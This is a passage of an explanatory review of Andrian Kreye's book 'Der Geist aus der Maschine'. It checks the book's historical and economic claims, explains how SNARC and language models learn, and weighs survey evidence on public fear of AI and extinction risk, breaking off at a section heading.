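# Andrian Kreye's book Der Geist aus der Maschine (2024): claims and reception

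## The book, its author and its use of history

*Der Geist aus der Maschine* (2024), by the journalist Andrian Kreye, is a German-language history of computers, the internet and artificial intelligence since 1989. Heyne published it in Munich, with a subtitle that translates as "a superfast human history of the digital universe". The main title means roughly "The Spirit from the Machine", though *Geist* can also mean mind or ghost.

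The book's 24 chapters are about what Kreye calls the digital society, which grew up around computers and the internet after 1989. He writes that information became more valuable in this society than raw materials and manufactured goods. Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do things for which people need intelligence, such as holding a conversation. Most of today's AI is based on machine learning, in which a program improves at a task from examples or rewards instead of having every rule written out. Generative AI produces text, images, video or code. Kreye looks back from the release of ChatGPT, a generative AI chatbot that the San Francisco company OpenAI launched in autumn 2022.

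### Reporter and witness

In 1985 Kreye was a founding editor of *Tempo*, a Hamburg "magazine for zeitgeist", according to his biography on Edge, an online forum for scientists and writers. From 1987 to 2006 he was a US correspondent for German publications and television stations, and he also reported from Bosnia, Colombia, Rwanda and Sudan. He joined the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a Munich daily, as its US cultural correspondent in 2000, according to the short profile *Andrian Kreye*. In 2007 he moved from New York to Germany to run the paper's arts and ideas section. He has been editor-at-large and a columnist there since autumn 2020.

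Kreye's years at *Tempo* help explain how the book reads. In *The Milieu of a Magazine*, Poerksen (2010) describes *Tempo*, which ran from 1986 to 1996, as a central organ of German New Journalism, a kind of reporting that borrows its techniques from fiction. Its writers took part in what they described instead of observing it neutrally. Christian Kracht, for instance, wrote about a day of firing Kalashnikovs and throwing grenades near the Afghan-Pakistani border. Poerksen also quotes the American writer Tom Wolfe on the school's four techniques: building the story out of scenes, using real dialogue, recording the small details that reveal people's social position, and showing everything from one person's point of view.

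Kreye's second chapter describes a rave called Toon Town, held in a San Francisco hall in the summer of 1991. At two in the morning, people in neon colours and silly hats are listening to a band that is "more hacker collective" than band. A side room has virtual-reality helmets that show green lines on a black ground, and a bar sells "smart drinks" that are supposed to help with thinking. Kreye tries what is on offer and attributes the tingling in his head to the noise. The next day, one of the ravers sits down at a Macintosh and logs in to The WELL, an early online community founded by Stewart Brand and Larry Brilliant. Kreye then turns to Brand's *Whole Earth Catalog* of 1968 to 1971, half magazine and half goods catalogue for the counterculture, which printed building instructions for solar panels next to a chapter on systems thinking. He argues that San Francisco's early internet enthusiasts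 were carrying on the hippie movement, whereas punk and the New York clubs had broken with it.

In the foreword, Kreye explains that he writes from his experience as a reporter and witness, without a historian's analysis. He leaves the conclusions to his readers, except for one he draws himself, that nobody needs to be afraid of AI.

As a witness, Kreye provides good evidence of what people believed at the time, including what he believed himself. He admits that in 1989 he had no wish to visit "these computer people", and that the instructions for connecting his modem stayed in a kitchen cupboard. A historian working from archives would probably not find that out, and it gives some idea of how a well-informed young reporter saw computers that year. But a witness cannot establish whether the people he happened to meet were the ones who mattered. Kreye moved among founders, scientists and authors,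 nearly all of them men. He defends his use of the masculine form in German by saying that it matches the reality of the field, and notes that women are only slowly getting leading parts in this history, mostly as whistleblowers (Frances Haugen) or critics (Timnit Gebru).

A second risk is that a subjective style can develop its own momentum and begin to arrange events in advance, as Poerksen warns. Anyone writing in 2024 about 1989 knows how things turned out, and may be tempted to treat the work of every laboratory as a step towards the smartphone. Kreye seems aware of this, since he concedes in the first sentence of his first chapter that the future is easiest to recognise once it is past.

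### From hunters and gatherers to the supernova

Kreye holds that the history of the digital world has gone through the same phases as that of the real one, and he names the chapters on its early decades after those phases: hunters and gatherers, antiquity, the Middle Ages, the Renaissance, the Enlightenment and the industrial revolution. In chapter 1 he calls digital technology the fourth "big bang" of the human mind, after fire, printing and electricity. He argues that fire widened the human diet and so let the brain grow, that printing spread ideas across the planet, and that electricity loosened the limits of space and time. In his account, computers now take over the brain's lower-level tasks, much as levers and engines once took over the work of muscles.

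Some of these labels describe their subjects. "Hunters and gatherers" refers to the researchers who had each foraged alone in a laboratory before institutes and networks brought them together. Other labels seem more to mark a place in the sequence. "The Middle Ages" is Kreye's title for the arrival of the World Wide Web, which his own chapter summary describes as the opening of a gate.

Kreye also gives a reason for choosing 1989. During the Cold War, he writes, governments paid for basic research without expecting a product. When the contest with the Soviet Union ended, they cut that funding, and scientists turned to corporations and investors who wanted results. One of his examples is Danny Hillis, a computer scientist whose Thinking Machines Corporation wired 64,000 processors together. At first only DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, took an interest. But the fall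 of the Berlin Wall is less convincing as a cause than as a date. Kreye's opening scene takes place in spring 1989, months before the Wall came down, in a laboratory that had existed since 1985, and he traces the internet to a military-funded network of 1969. The end of the Cold War does explain the change in who funded the research, which is still important because so much of the book concerns companies.

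Kreye begins at the Media Lab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he met the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, then moves on to San Francisco, the White House of the 1990s and its internet laws, and the web. After two chapters on a new kind of intellectual, he turns to Amazon's conquest of the book trade and digital entrepreneurs' plans for outer space. Chapter 9 is about Germany, which in Kreye's account invented the new AI and then squandered its position as second in the digital world. In Chapter 10 he asks why lies and hatred travel faster online than truth and kindness, and dates the problem to the 1980s. Chapter 11 covers the quarrel between AI enthusiasts and prophets of doom, who in Kreye's view were splitting into camps twenty years before the boom. The next chapters cover the Arab uprisings, Donald Trump's election, a Ku Klux Klan leader in Florida whom Kreye credits with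 laying the foundations of online hate, an Australian hacker who took on the powerful, and the public backlash against technology companies. Chapter 16 is about surveillance and a small London firm that, in Kreye's words, used it to hijack the US elections for Trump. Three chapters on Facebook cover the company's size, the documents a whistleblower made public, and the part its algorithms played in a genocide in Southeast Asia, and are followed by Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. The last four chapters are about AI. They cover its defeat of the world champion at the board game Go, its leap into daily life, its rise to "new operating system of the world" despite the nonsense it produced, and the struggle over who controls it, in which Europe declares itself the centre of a digital humanism, the view that human values and law should shape digital technology.

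Judging by page counts in the printed edition, between about a fifth and a little over a quarter of the book is about AI. There are 346 pages from the start of the foreword to the last page before the list of sources. Chapters 21 to 24 fill 62 of them, or 18 percent. Including chapters 9 and 11 raises the total to 94 pages, or 27 percent, and the pages on Minsky in chapter 1 would raise it slightly more. The chapters on online hate, surveillance and Facebook fill 70 pages, or 94 with the chapter on Musk, which is the longest in the book at 24 pages.

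Readers who buy the book to learn about AI will therefore spend nearly three quarters of it on other subjects. Kreye would presumably say this is deliberate. In the foreword he argues that AI dates from the 1950s, that the digital society took decades to form, and that people who lived through that change are not unprepared for AI. His argument depends on how closely the past resembles the present, and one of his comparisons is specific enough to check.

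### The East India Company comparison

In the foreword, Kreye compares Silicon Valley to the East India Company, the British trading corporation that came to rule much of India. He argues that Silicon Valley, like the Company, is richer and therefore more powerful than the nation it operates from. At its height around 1800, the Company had more wealth than the Crown and more soldiers, 200,000 of them, and the Crown then stepped in, mainly with laws. For the present day, Kreye compares the combined 2021 income of Amazon, Apple, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, 1.4 trillion dollars, with the 2022 budget of the US armed forces, which was 766 billion, a little more than half as much.

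Both modern figures are about right. McGarry (2022), in *FY2022 National Defense Authorization Act*, a briefing for the US Congress, gives 768.3 billion dollars as the president's request for national defence that year. The Hustle, in *Even in the face of antitrust scrutiny, Big Tech is on pace* (2021), has the five companies heading for 1.4 trillion. (Two of the five, Amazon and Microsoft, have their headquarters near Seattle, a long way from Silicon Valley.)

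Kreye misuses these figures. The 1.4 trillion is revenue, the total customers paid before the companies deducted any costs. When Amazon sells a toaster from its own stock, for example, the whole price counts as revenue, though much of it goes to the manufacturer. Profit was far smaller. The Hustle expected the five firms' combined profit over the almost two years since the start of the pandemic to reach perhaps 500 billion dollars.

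Kreye compares the five companies' sales with only one part of what the state spends. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Final Monthly Treasury Statement* (2021), the federal government took in 4.05 trillion dollars in the fiscal year that ended in September 2021, nearly three times the five companies' sales. Individual income tax alone brought in 2.04 trillion. The government spent 6.82 trillion in total, of which 755 billion, about 11 percent, went to national defence. When income is compared with income, the government is well ahead, even without the taxes that states and cities collect.

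Kreye could have picked a more helpful number to support his claim that the five companies were richer than the United States. The federal government ran a deficit of 2.77 trillion dollars that year while the companies made large profits, so they were better off in the sense of having money left over. But a government that can cover a gap of that size in a single year is hardly poor, and the claim was about the nation, whose wealth is everything its people, firms and public bodies own. The five companies had a combined market value of about 10 trillion dollars by The Hustle's figures. Five companies can be richer than many countries, but these can hardly be richer than the United States, because its national wealth already includes whatever part of their shares Americans hold.

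The eighteenth-century half of the comparison has problems too. The size of the army is plausible, but the date looks early. A textbook from NIOS, India's open-school institute, puts the Company's three armies at about 200,000 men by 1824, and Cartwright writes in *The Armies of the East India Company* that the force eventually passed 250,000, so 1800 was not the peak. The Company also does not look richer than the Crown. According to the National Army Museum in London, misrule and a series of financial crises led to government bail-outs, closer state intervention and the loss of the Company's trading monopolies.

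The laws also came before the Company's high point. A booklet from Basildon Heritage, a local history group, names the two decisive acts as the Regulating Act of 1773 and William Pitt the Younger's India Act of 1784, which established government control over the Company's political policy. If the army reached 200,000 men only in the decades after 1800, the Company was already answering to the government by then, and the army's size is poor evidence that a private business had outgrown the state.

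Without the comparison of wealth, there is still good evidence for a more modest claim, that when a private company gathers powers people expect a state to hold, the state eventually responds with law. Parliament did so in 1773 and 1784, earlier than Kreye says, which if anything strengthens his argument. He points to first moves by the US executive and by European lawmakers against the technology companies, and The Hustle counted competition cases against them in Australia, the European Union, India, Britain and the United States in 2021. Even here, the parallel is weaker in one respect. Parliament had the opportunity to act because the East India Company was in financial trouble and needed help. The five technology companies needed no help in 2021, so governments had to proceed without the bargaining power that comes with a bail-out.

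## How the book explains artificial intelligence

### A visit to Marvin Minsky

When Kreye visited the Media Lab in spring 1989, he met Marvin Minsky. The other scientists held Minsky in awe, but Kreye did not recognise his name. Kreye had assumed that power and speed were all that mattered in computers. Minsky told him that in future the number of other computers a machine was connected to would matter more. Kreye did not understand the remark and only later recognised it as a forecast of the internet.

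In much of the first chapter, an expert says something puzzling, Kreye as a young reporter fails to follow, and the older Kreye explains what he missed. This is kind to lay readers, because the person asking the questions knows as little as they do. But the technical explanations are thin. Kreye spends only two short sentences on how Minsky's first learning machine learned. He says that someone put in signals, and the artificial neurons stored each correct response after a reward.

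### How SNARC learned

The machine was SNARC, the "stochastic neural-analog reinforcement calculator" of 1951 ("stochastic" means that chance plays a part). It was an early neural network, which consists of simple connected units, or artificial neurons, and learns by changing the strength of the connections. Unlike today's neural networks, which are programs, SNARC was hardware. Kreye describes a crude device about 35 centimetres long, with vacuum tubes, electric motors and parts of a bomber's autopilot on a wooden board. It had forty neurons and learned to move through a virtual maze like a rat looking for food.

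The whole machine, called SNARC, was about as big as a grand piano, Minsky says in *Show and tell*, an interview he recorded in 2011. He lent it to students at Dartmouth College, and ten years later nobody could find it. Only one neuron and some photographs remain, he says in *Learning machine theories after SNARC*, so Kreye's 35 centimetres may well be the length of that neuron. Kreye also places the work at Princeton, where Minsky was a graduate student, but the magazine *The Scientist* reports that Minsky built SNARC in Boston with a fellow student, Dean Edmonds, using money found by the Harvard psychologist George Miller. The size matters much more than the location, because a reader who imagines one small board will not see how the machine could be a network.

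Each neuron had a knob like the volume control on a radio. The setting was the probability that a signal coming in would lead to a signal going out, from zero with the knob turned right down to one with it turned right up. Minsky and Edmonds wired the neurons together at random. As Minsky explains it, the machine then learned as follows:

1. A signal enters the network, and some of the neurons pass it on, perhaps 20 of the 40.
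2. In each neuron that has passed it on, a capacitor (a part that stores electric charge) fills up. The charge drains away over a few seconds, which gives the neuron a short-term memory of having fired.
3. If the experimenter likes the result, he presses a button to give a reward.
4. A motor starts and pulls a chain that runs to all forty knobs. A magnetic clutch connects a knob to the chain only if that neuron's capacitor still holds some charge. Those knobs turn up a little, and the more recently the neuron fired, the further its knob turns.
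5. The next time a signal reaches these neurons, they are more likely to pass it on.

In an example with invented numbers, every knob starts at 50 percent. After one reward, the knob of a neuron that has just fired might be at 55 percent, that of a neuron that fired two seconds earlier at 52, and that of a neuron that stayed silent still at 50. After many rewards, signals tend to take the routes that lead out of the maze. Everything SNARC had learned was in the settings of its forty knobs, without a map or a rule such as "turn left here".

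The "rats", as Minsky and Edmonds called the signals, began to make fewer wrong turns. But Minsky recalls that the machine learned slowly and could not learn some things at all, and he soon concluded that the theory behind it was not good enough. One weakness is that, in the fourth step, the chain turns up every neuron that fired recently, including those that contributed nothing to the success.

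Kreye calls Minsky's SNARC the first machine to develop something like behaviour, but the first was probably a machine built earlier by Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories. Shannon's machine used relays, which are electrical switches, to learn its way through a maze, and Minsky says that he "sort of copied" it.

### From SNARC to language models

Kreye sees SNARC as the beginning of the machine learning done in huge neural networks seventy years later. The comparison is accurate for part of how developers now train language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

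They start with a network that has random values for its parameters, the adjustable numbers that correspond to SNARC's knobs. The network receives a stretch of text and calculates a probability for every possible next piece, which may be a word or part of one. After "the rat found its way out of the", it might give "maze" a probability of 2 percent. If the original text continues with "maze", the training program works out whether a small increase or a small decrease in each parameter would have raised that probability, and changes each one slightly that way. The program repeats this for trillions of pieces of text.

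The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on feedback. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people, or another model trained on people's judgements, rate them. In mathematics and programming, software can often check whether an answer is right. The training program then changes the parameters to make answers like the successful ones more likely.

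This later training works on the same principle as SNARC. The machine tries something, a reward follows, and whatever led to the reward becomes more likely. Both also store what they learn in the strengths of their connections. But a language model acquires most of its command of language in the first stage of training, which doesn't reward actions and corrects each parameter individually, up or down, rather than sending one signal to all the neurons, as SNARC did with its forty. SNARC also kept learning while it ran, whereas a language model's parameters normally stay fixed during use.

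Minsky thought SNARC lacked prediction. He recalled that his doctoral thesis was about machines that would look ahead and compare predictions instead of responding at random. He had in mind a machine that foresees what will happen, which is much more than guessing the next word. Still, today's language models learn first of all by predicting, and a reader who knows only about the maze and the reward would not realize this.

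### Neurons, parameters and physics

Kreye writes that the later networks would consist of 100 billion artificial neurons. Developers normally give the size of a network in parameters, and the number of parameters can differ greatly from the number of neurons. For example, a layer of 1,000 neurons that each receive the same 1,000 inputs has 1,001,000 parameters. Each neuron has a separate connection strength for every input, which makes 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 parameters. Each neuron also has a bias, an adjustable number that makes it respond more or less easily, which adds another 1,000.

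In a network made entirely of such layers, 100 billion parameters would mean only about 100 million neurons, and 100 billion neurons would need about 100 trillion parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. Kreye's figure is therefore about the right size for the parameters of a large model of that time, but far too high for its neurons. He may have been thinking of the human brain, which is often said to have about 100 billion nerve cells. Confusing neurons with parameters would not have changed the figure for SNARC, which had forty neurons with one knob each.

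A few lines later, Kreye claims that these are the first machines to follow the rules of computer science instead of the natural laws of physics. Taken literally, this is false, and SNARC is an especially poor example because it did not run a program. Its short-term memory was an electric charge that leaked away through a resistor, and it learned by means of a motor and a chain.

A related but more sensible idea is that people can find out what a program will do by studying its instructions and mostly ignoring the chip, and that the same program can run on very different hardware. In his foreword, Kreye mentions a laboratory on Lake Geneva where scientists are developing an AI that runs on human cells instead of silicon. Physics still determines how fast the calculation goes and how much electricity it uses. On this reading, AI was not the first case, because payroll software fits the description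 equally well. The historian Thomas Haigh notes in *Conjoined Twins* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) that in 1945, six years before SNARC, John von Neumann had described a computer that fetches coded instructions from its own memory.

### What the Dartmouth meeting was about

Kreye recounts how the field got its name. In 1955 John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth, applied to the Rockefeller Foundation for money for a conference on the "stochastic neural analog reinforcement calculation" that Minsky had developed. No committee would have understood the phrase, so McCarthy named the procedure "artificial intelligence". In Kreye's view, the mystification of the technology began with that name.

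The baffling phrase is SNARC's full name, and the application had a much wider subject. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) planned a two-month study by ten people and listed seven topics: programming computers to simulate the higher functions of the brain, the use of language, neural networks, the difficulty of calculations, self-improvement, abstraction, and the role of randomness in creativity. Minsky is one of nine researchers named under neural networks. The conjecture connecting the topics was that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

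The applicants even had doubts about SNARC's method. Minsky wrote in his research plan that a machine that learns by trial and error would get through a complicated environment "only through painfully slow steps" unless it could form abstractions. McCarthy likewise expected little from trial and error applied directly to what a machine senses and how it moves, and he wanted to study language. The applicants used "artificial intelligence" as the name for a goal, and they differed about how to reach it.

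Kreye's claim that McCarthy picked the name for effect is better supported. McCarthy (1987) writes in *The Dartmouth Conference* that he and Shannon had recently collected papers under the modest title *Automata Studies*, and that many of the contributions seemed pedestrian to him. This time he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast". Mishra (2024), in *What's in a name?*, quotes another reason from McCarthy's papers. McCarthy hoped to escape association with cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things, and to avoid either accepting its founder Norbert Wiener as a guru or having to argue with him. McCarthy wrote the 1987 account from memory, so it may be inaccurate, but neither reason involves disguising Minsky's procedure. Haigh, too, describes the term as a brand that helped a few elite institutions win support for their research.

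### A mind made of mindless parts

The development that led from SNARC to ChatGPT was interrupted soon after Dartmouth. Minsky turned to symbolic AI, in which people write knowledge down as explicit concepts and rules, and he later co-wrote a book on the limits of a simple neural network. Haigh found in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) that neural networks had almost vanished from the leading AI textbooks by the 1980s. One textbook from 1983 dismissed them in two sentences. By the time Kreye met him in 1989, Minsky, who had helped found the field, had long since moved away from the approach that eventually produced today's chatbots.

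By then Minsky had recently published *The Society of Mind*. Its central idea, as Kreye quotes it, is that a mind can consist of many small parts that are mindless on their own. Minsky calls these parts agents. Each does one simple thing that requires no thought, and real intelligence comes about when they work together in very particular ways. When someone picks up a cup of tea, for example, one agent might locate the cup, another move the arm and another close the fingers, and none of them needs any idea of what tea is. The hard part for a theory of this kind is specifying which arrangements produce a mind, because simple parts alone are not enough.

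The agents differ from SNARC's neurons in that each agent has a definite job, while a neuron in an untrained network has none. The theory grew out of conversations between Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert in the early 1970s, according to *Examining the Society of Mind*. Minsky also drew on Sigmund Freud, whose three layers of the mind he says he expanded to six.

Kreye is also interested in the book's form. Each chapter stands on its own and the ideas connect to one another in all directions, which reminds him of hypertext, the system of clickable links that the web runs on. He then turns to "parallel thinking" and to Danny Hillis, a student of Minsky's, whose computer with 64,000 linked processors was supposed to show how parallel thinking might work in practice.

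Most computers until then had carried out one operation after another. To brighten a picture made of 64,000 dots, such a machine needs 64,000 steps, while a machine with 64,000 processors can brighten all the dots at once. The gain disappears when every step needs the result of the one before. Kreye also reports that at first no software could make full use of the machine. Parallel computing turned out to be important for neural networks, because training them consists largely of multiplications that processors can do at the same time. It makes a calculation faster but no more like a mind, despite what the name Thinking Machines suggests.

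Kreye's chain of linked ideas, pages and processors is easy to remember and conveys why people at MIT felt that everything was coming together, but it can mislead as an explanation of AI. Training a neural network changes the strength of its connections, whereas a hypertext link only takes a reader to another page and a cable between processors only carries data.

### The AI winter

Kreye visited Minsky during an AI winter, a period when funding for AI research and interest in it declined. Kreye explains that expectations had been far too high for a technology that could at first automate only simple procedures.

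The boom before this winter rested mainly on expert systems and had little to do with machines that learn. Expert systems are programs that apply rules engineers have drawn up after interviewing specialists. Haigh's example is XCON, which the computer manufacturer DEC used to turn customers' requirements into instructions for building their machines. The first version had 480 rules, and DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than 40 million dollars a year. But by 1989 DEC was employing 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems and their rules. Companies that had bought software to automate expertise had to hire new experts to maintain it, which few could afford for long. Attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after 1986 and reached its lowest point around 1999, according to a later column in Communications of the ACM.

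These dates are a further problem for Kreye's emphasis on the fall of the Berlin Wall. DARPA had already given up its flagship AI project, a self-driving land vehicle, at the end of 1987. Haigh attributes the agency's retreat to disappointing results and budget cuts under President Reagan. The end of the Cold War therefore cannot have started the AI winter, though it may have prolonged it.

Kreye also says that AI was "once again" a niche. This fits most histories, which count an earlier AI winter in the 1970s. Haigh disputes that earlier winter in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, arguing that the research community grew steadily during that decade. If Haigh is right, Kreye visited Minsky's office during the first real AI winter.

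### From the laboratory to daily life

While expert systems were failing, other researchers kept working on neural networks under labels such as machine learning and pattern recognition. Their work led to the AI of the 2010s and 2020s. In his summary of chapter 9, Kreye credits Germany with the "new artificial intelligence" but names no person or work behind it. He must mean some later step, because in his first chapter machine learning begins with an American in 1951. A German contribution would not be surprising. Haigh points out that English-language histories have treated AI as an almost entirely Anglo-American project, and he expects that historians will have to revise this view.

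According to Kreye, the Go champion in chapter 21 was the first person to encounter AI as a being. He presumably means Lee Sedol, the South Korean player who lost to Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016. AlphaGo trained partly by playing against itself, with winning as the reward, so in this respect it was closer to SNARC than a chatbot is. A great player's feeling that he was facing someone is good evidence of how strong and unfamiliar the program's play was, but much weaker evidence about what the program is.

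Chapter 22 is titled "The iPhone Moment", and the comparison suits Kreye's own material, because people remember the launch dates of both the iPhone and ChatGPT, although the research behind them had been going on for years. Kreye heard about screens that would respond to touch at the Media Lab in 1989, eighteen years before Apple sold its first iPhone. In the foreword, he writes that others had also built chatbots like ChatGPT, but only OpenAI did not care that the technology was still too immature for a mass release.

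In chapter 23, Kreye describes AI as an operating system, the software on which a computer's other programs run. The metaphor implies that all sorts of other work now depends on AI. The way language models learn helps to explain the nonsense he complains of in the same chapter. Predicting the next piece of text teaches a model to write what people would plausibly write, and a false sentence can be as plausible as a true one. Further training on feedback counteracts this, but it works best where someone can check the answer. A program can be run against tests, but a person rating a fluent essay may easily miss an invented quotation.

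## What the book says about fear, danger, promise and hype

An invented quotation in an essay is a small case of the false information that many people fear from AI. Kreye turns to such fears early in his foreword, and his argument runs roughly like this:

1. Many people are afraid of AI: almost half of Germans and more than half of Americans, with the numbers rising.
2. Their fears are concrete. They fear losing control, losing their jobs, worsening injustice, false news, digital attacks and autonomous weapons.
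3. The end of humanity is the least of their worries, even though some AI pioneers paint horror scenarios about it.
4. The concrete fears are justified, because digital technologies have been making these problems worse for some time.
5. The fears are also symptoms of future shock, the disorientation people feel when change comes too fast.
6. AI did not come out of nowhere, and people have had decades to gather experience with digital technology.
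7. That experience can take away people's fear and sharpen their caution, and nobody need be afraid.

Kreye gives the promises much less room. He writes that AI may enable the progress that solves the climate catastrophe, disease and the overuse of natural resources. These problems have different obstacles. For many diseases the obstacle is a lack of knowledge, and AI already helps there. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. But governments have known for decades what causes climate change. Even if AI found a better material for batteries, people would still have to build the factories and close the coal plants. In Germany, the belief that technology can solve society's central problems has weakened slightly since 2017, according to *TechnikRadar 2026* (2026), a survey by acatech, the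 national academy of engineering.

### How many people are afraid

Kreye refers to surveys by the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt) and by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew regularly asks US adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* puts the share who are more concerned at 37 percent in 2021 and 52 percent in 2023. These figures fit Kreye's "more than half" and, roughly, his "only a third" three years earlier. But being more concerned than excited is much milder than being afraid.

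The German figure is harder to trace. The closest match is in *Prevalence and acceptance of generative AI in Germany and in German workplaces*, where Schlude, Schwind and colleagues report a bidt survey of 3,020 internet users from the summer of 2023. Just under half agreed that the increasing use of generative AI could lead to humanity losing control over it. Only 26 percent saw mainly risks in the technology, and 46 percent thought risks and opportunities were balanced. If this is Kreye's source, he has presented agreement that humanity could lose control as fear of AI as a whole. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2024), a political foundation close to Germany's Christian Democrats, asked about fear directly, and 28 percent of respondents said they felt afraid when they thought about developments in AI.

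"Rising" was true when Kreye wrote it, but the American figure has hardly moved since. Pew Research Center put it at 51 percent in 2024, 50 in 2025 and 52 in June 2026. In 2026, though, 71 percent of Americans thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64 percent in 2024.

*Ergebnisbericht zum bidt-Digitalbarometer 2025* (Schlude, Harles and colleagues, 2025) analyses a survey of 9,031 people in Germany, including some who seldom or never go online. Among those who had heard of AI, 41 percent agreed that humanity could lose control of generative AI, and 50 percent expected it to destroy jobs. Yet 23 percent thought AI's opportunities outweighed its risks and 22 percent thought the opposite, almost the same shares as in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

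People also seem to expect others, rather than themselves, to lose their jobs to AI. In autumn 2024 only 4 percent of German employees thought they would lose their work entirely within ten years, down from 11 percent in 2023, according to bidt's *The hype surrounding generative AI is levelling off*. More than half still expected AI to lead to job losses in general.

Still, in Bitkom's survey *KI macht Spaß* (2026), 42 percent of respondents in Germany said they would rather live in a world without AI, including a third of those who use it. Bitkom is the association of Germany's digital industry, so it has little reason to exaggerate dislike of the industry's products.

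### The least of their worries

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Pew Research Center, 2025) asked people to explain their views in their own words. Among the 57 percent who rated the risks for society as high, 27 percent mainly feared that AI would erode human abilities and connections, for instance by making people lazy. Another 18 percent named false information, 17 percent the difficulty of controlling AI, and 11 percent crime and other misuse. Extinction is not one of these main reasons, though some of those who mentioned control may have had it in mind. Kreye is therefore right that everyday worries come first, but his list omits the most common one, that people will forget how to think for themselves.

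Extinction may well rank low among people's concerns, but many people do worry about it when pollsters ask directly. In early 2026 the polling company YouGov found that 41 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that some technology would end the human race, while 84 percent were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation. When an earlier YouGov poll asked about AI in particular, 46 percent were concerned that it would end the human race.

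Believing that AI could end humanity doesn't seem to affect American voters' politics much. In a poll of 3,008 voters that Jain discusses in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27 percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, while 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives.

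Politicians can learn from such polls what voters care about, but not how likely a danger is or how bad it would be. Researchers' opinions are somewhat better evidence of that. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers, whose median answer was a 5 percent chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. If that outcome killed everyone, a 5 percent chance would amount to 400 million expected deaths, which would be worth worrying about even if every voter ranked it last.

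But the estimate is shaky, because the researchers' answers were inconsistent. Some of them were asked a narrower question, about the same outcome caused by humans failing to control AI. Their median answer was 10 percent, higher than for the broader question, even though the narrower event can't be more likely. The researchers don't know the probability, and the survey shows only that many experts consider the danger real.

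### Future shock and thirty years of practice

Kreye sees future shock in the AI boom, with institutions dissolving and machines taking over intellectual work. The American writer Alvin Toffler made the term famous with his 1970 book *Future Shock*. He compared it to culture shock, which people feel abroad when the customs they rely on stop working. In future shock, people stay at home and their own society changes faster than they can adapt.

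The evidence for this diagnosis is mixed. The American figures jumped by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, which is consistent with a shock. In Germany, however, acatech finds no growing pessimism about technology since 2017, a period that includes the whole AI boom so far.

If unfamiliarity caused the fear, it ought to fade with use. In the 2025 German survey, Schlude and colleagues found that 33 percent of people who had used generative AI thought humanity could lose control of it, compared with 47 percent of those who had not. Using it may have calmed them, or they may have been calmer to begin with. Users and non-users hardly differed in their views on job losses. Young Americans have become steadily more worried, even though they grew up in the digital society and most of them use chatbots. According to Pew Research Center, the share of adults under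 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 55 percent in 2026.

Future shock would explain why people are afraid, but someone overwhelmed by the pace of change may still be right about where it leads. Kreye accepts this, since he also calls the fears justified.

His case for calm depends more on the claim that people have dealt with runaway software before and can build on that experience today. One example is the Morris worm of November 1988, which a graduate student released from a computer at MIT a few months before Kreye's visit there. The program copied itself far faster than the student had intended and disabled thousands of machines. Programmers took it apart within days, and the US government paid for a permanent emergency team at Carnegie Mellon University soon afterwards.

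Experts could read the worm's instructions, though, whereas nobody can work out a neural network's behaviour by reading its parameters. Kreye himself writes in chapter 1 that the makers of AI would soon understand its abilities only in principle. His chapters on Facebook also suggest that people tend to gain experience only after the damage is done. That is tolerable when a society can repair the damage and do better next time, but experience would not help with a catastrophe that left nobody to learn from it.

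### Did the press misread Stephen Hawking?

Kreye complains that the press mostly quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking as if he had warned that AI would soon end humanity. Kreye writes that Hawking was only stating a basic certainty of science, that nobody can know anything for sure before there is proof.

In December 2014 Hawking told the BBC that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." His reason was that such an AI could redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, and humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. He did warn of the end of humanity, but he gave no date, so anyone who reported that he announced an imminent end misquoted him.

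Kreye relies on Hawking's speech at the Web Summit in Lisbon in November 2017, four months before his death. Hawking said that AI could be the best or the worst event in the history of civilisation, and that "we just don't know" which. It might help people, ignore them or conceivably destroy them. He called himself an optimist who believed that people could create AI for the good of the world. Kreye quotes the speech fairly and at length in a passage about journalists who made Hawking sound too gloomy, but one slip makes Hawking sound a little gloomier than he did in English. In CNBC's report, Hawking expected "great disruption to our economy", whereas in Kreye's German AI could lastingly destroy the economic system.

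The Lisbon speech was more hopeful than the interview, but the two are compatible. Not knowing whether AI will destroy humanity is a reason for caution, and Hawking told his audience to prepare for the risks well in advance.

Kreye's own conclusion has the same problem. After quoting Hawking, he agrees that nobody knows whether AI will harm humanity, but a page or two earlier he writes that only one thing is certain, that nobody needs to be afraid. Taken as predictions, these statements contradict each other, because someone who doesn't know whether a thing is harmful can't be certain that it is safe.

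The most charitable reading is that Kreye is giving advice about attitude. Frightened people freeze or follow whoever promises to protect them, while careful people find out how a thing works and demand rules for it. A mountain guide can tell a group not to be afraid without promising that there will be no avalanche. Kreye's closing remark about taking away fear and sharpening caution supports this reading. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't justify the word "certain", and Kreye gives no evidence that nobody need be afraid.

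### Fairy dust

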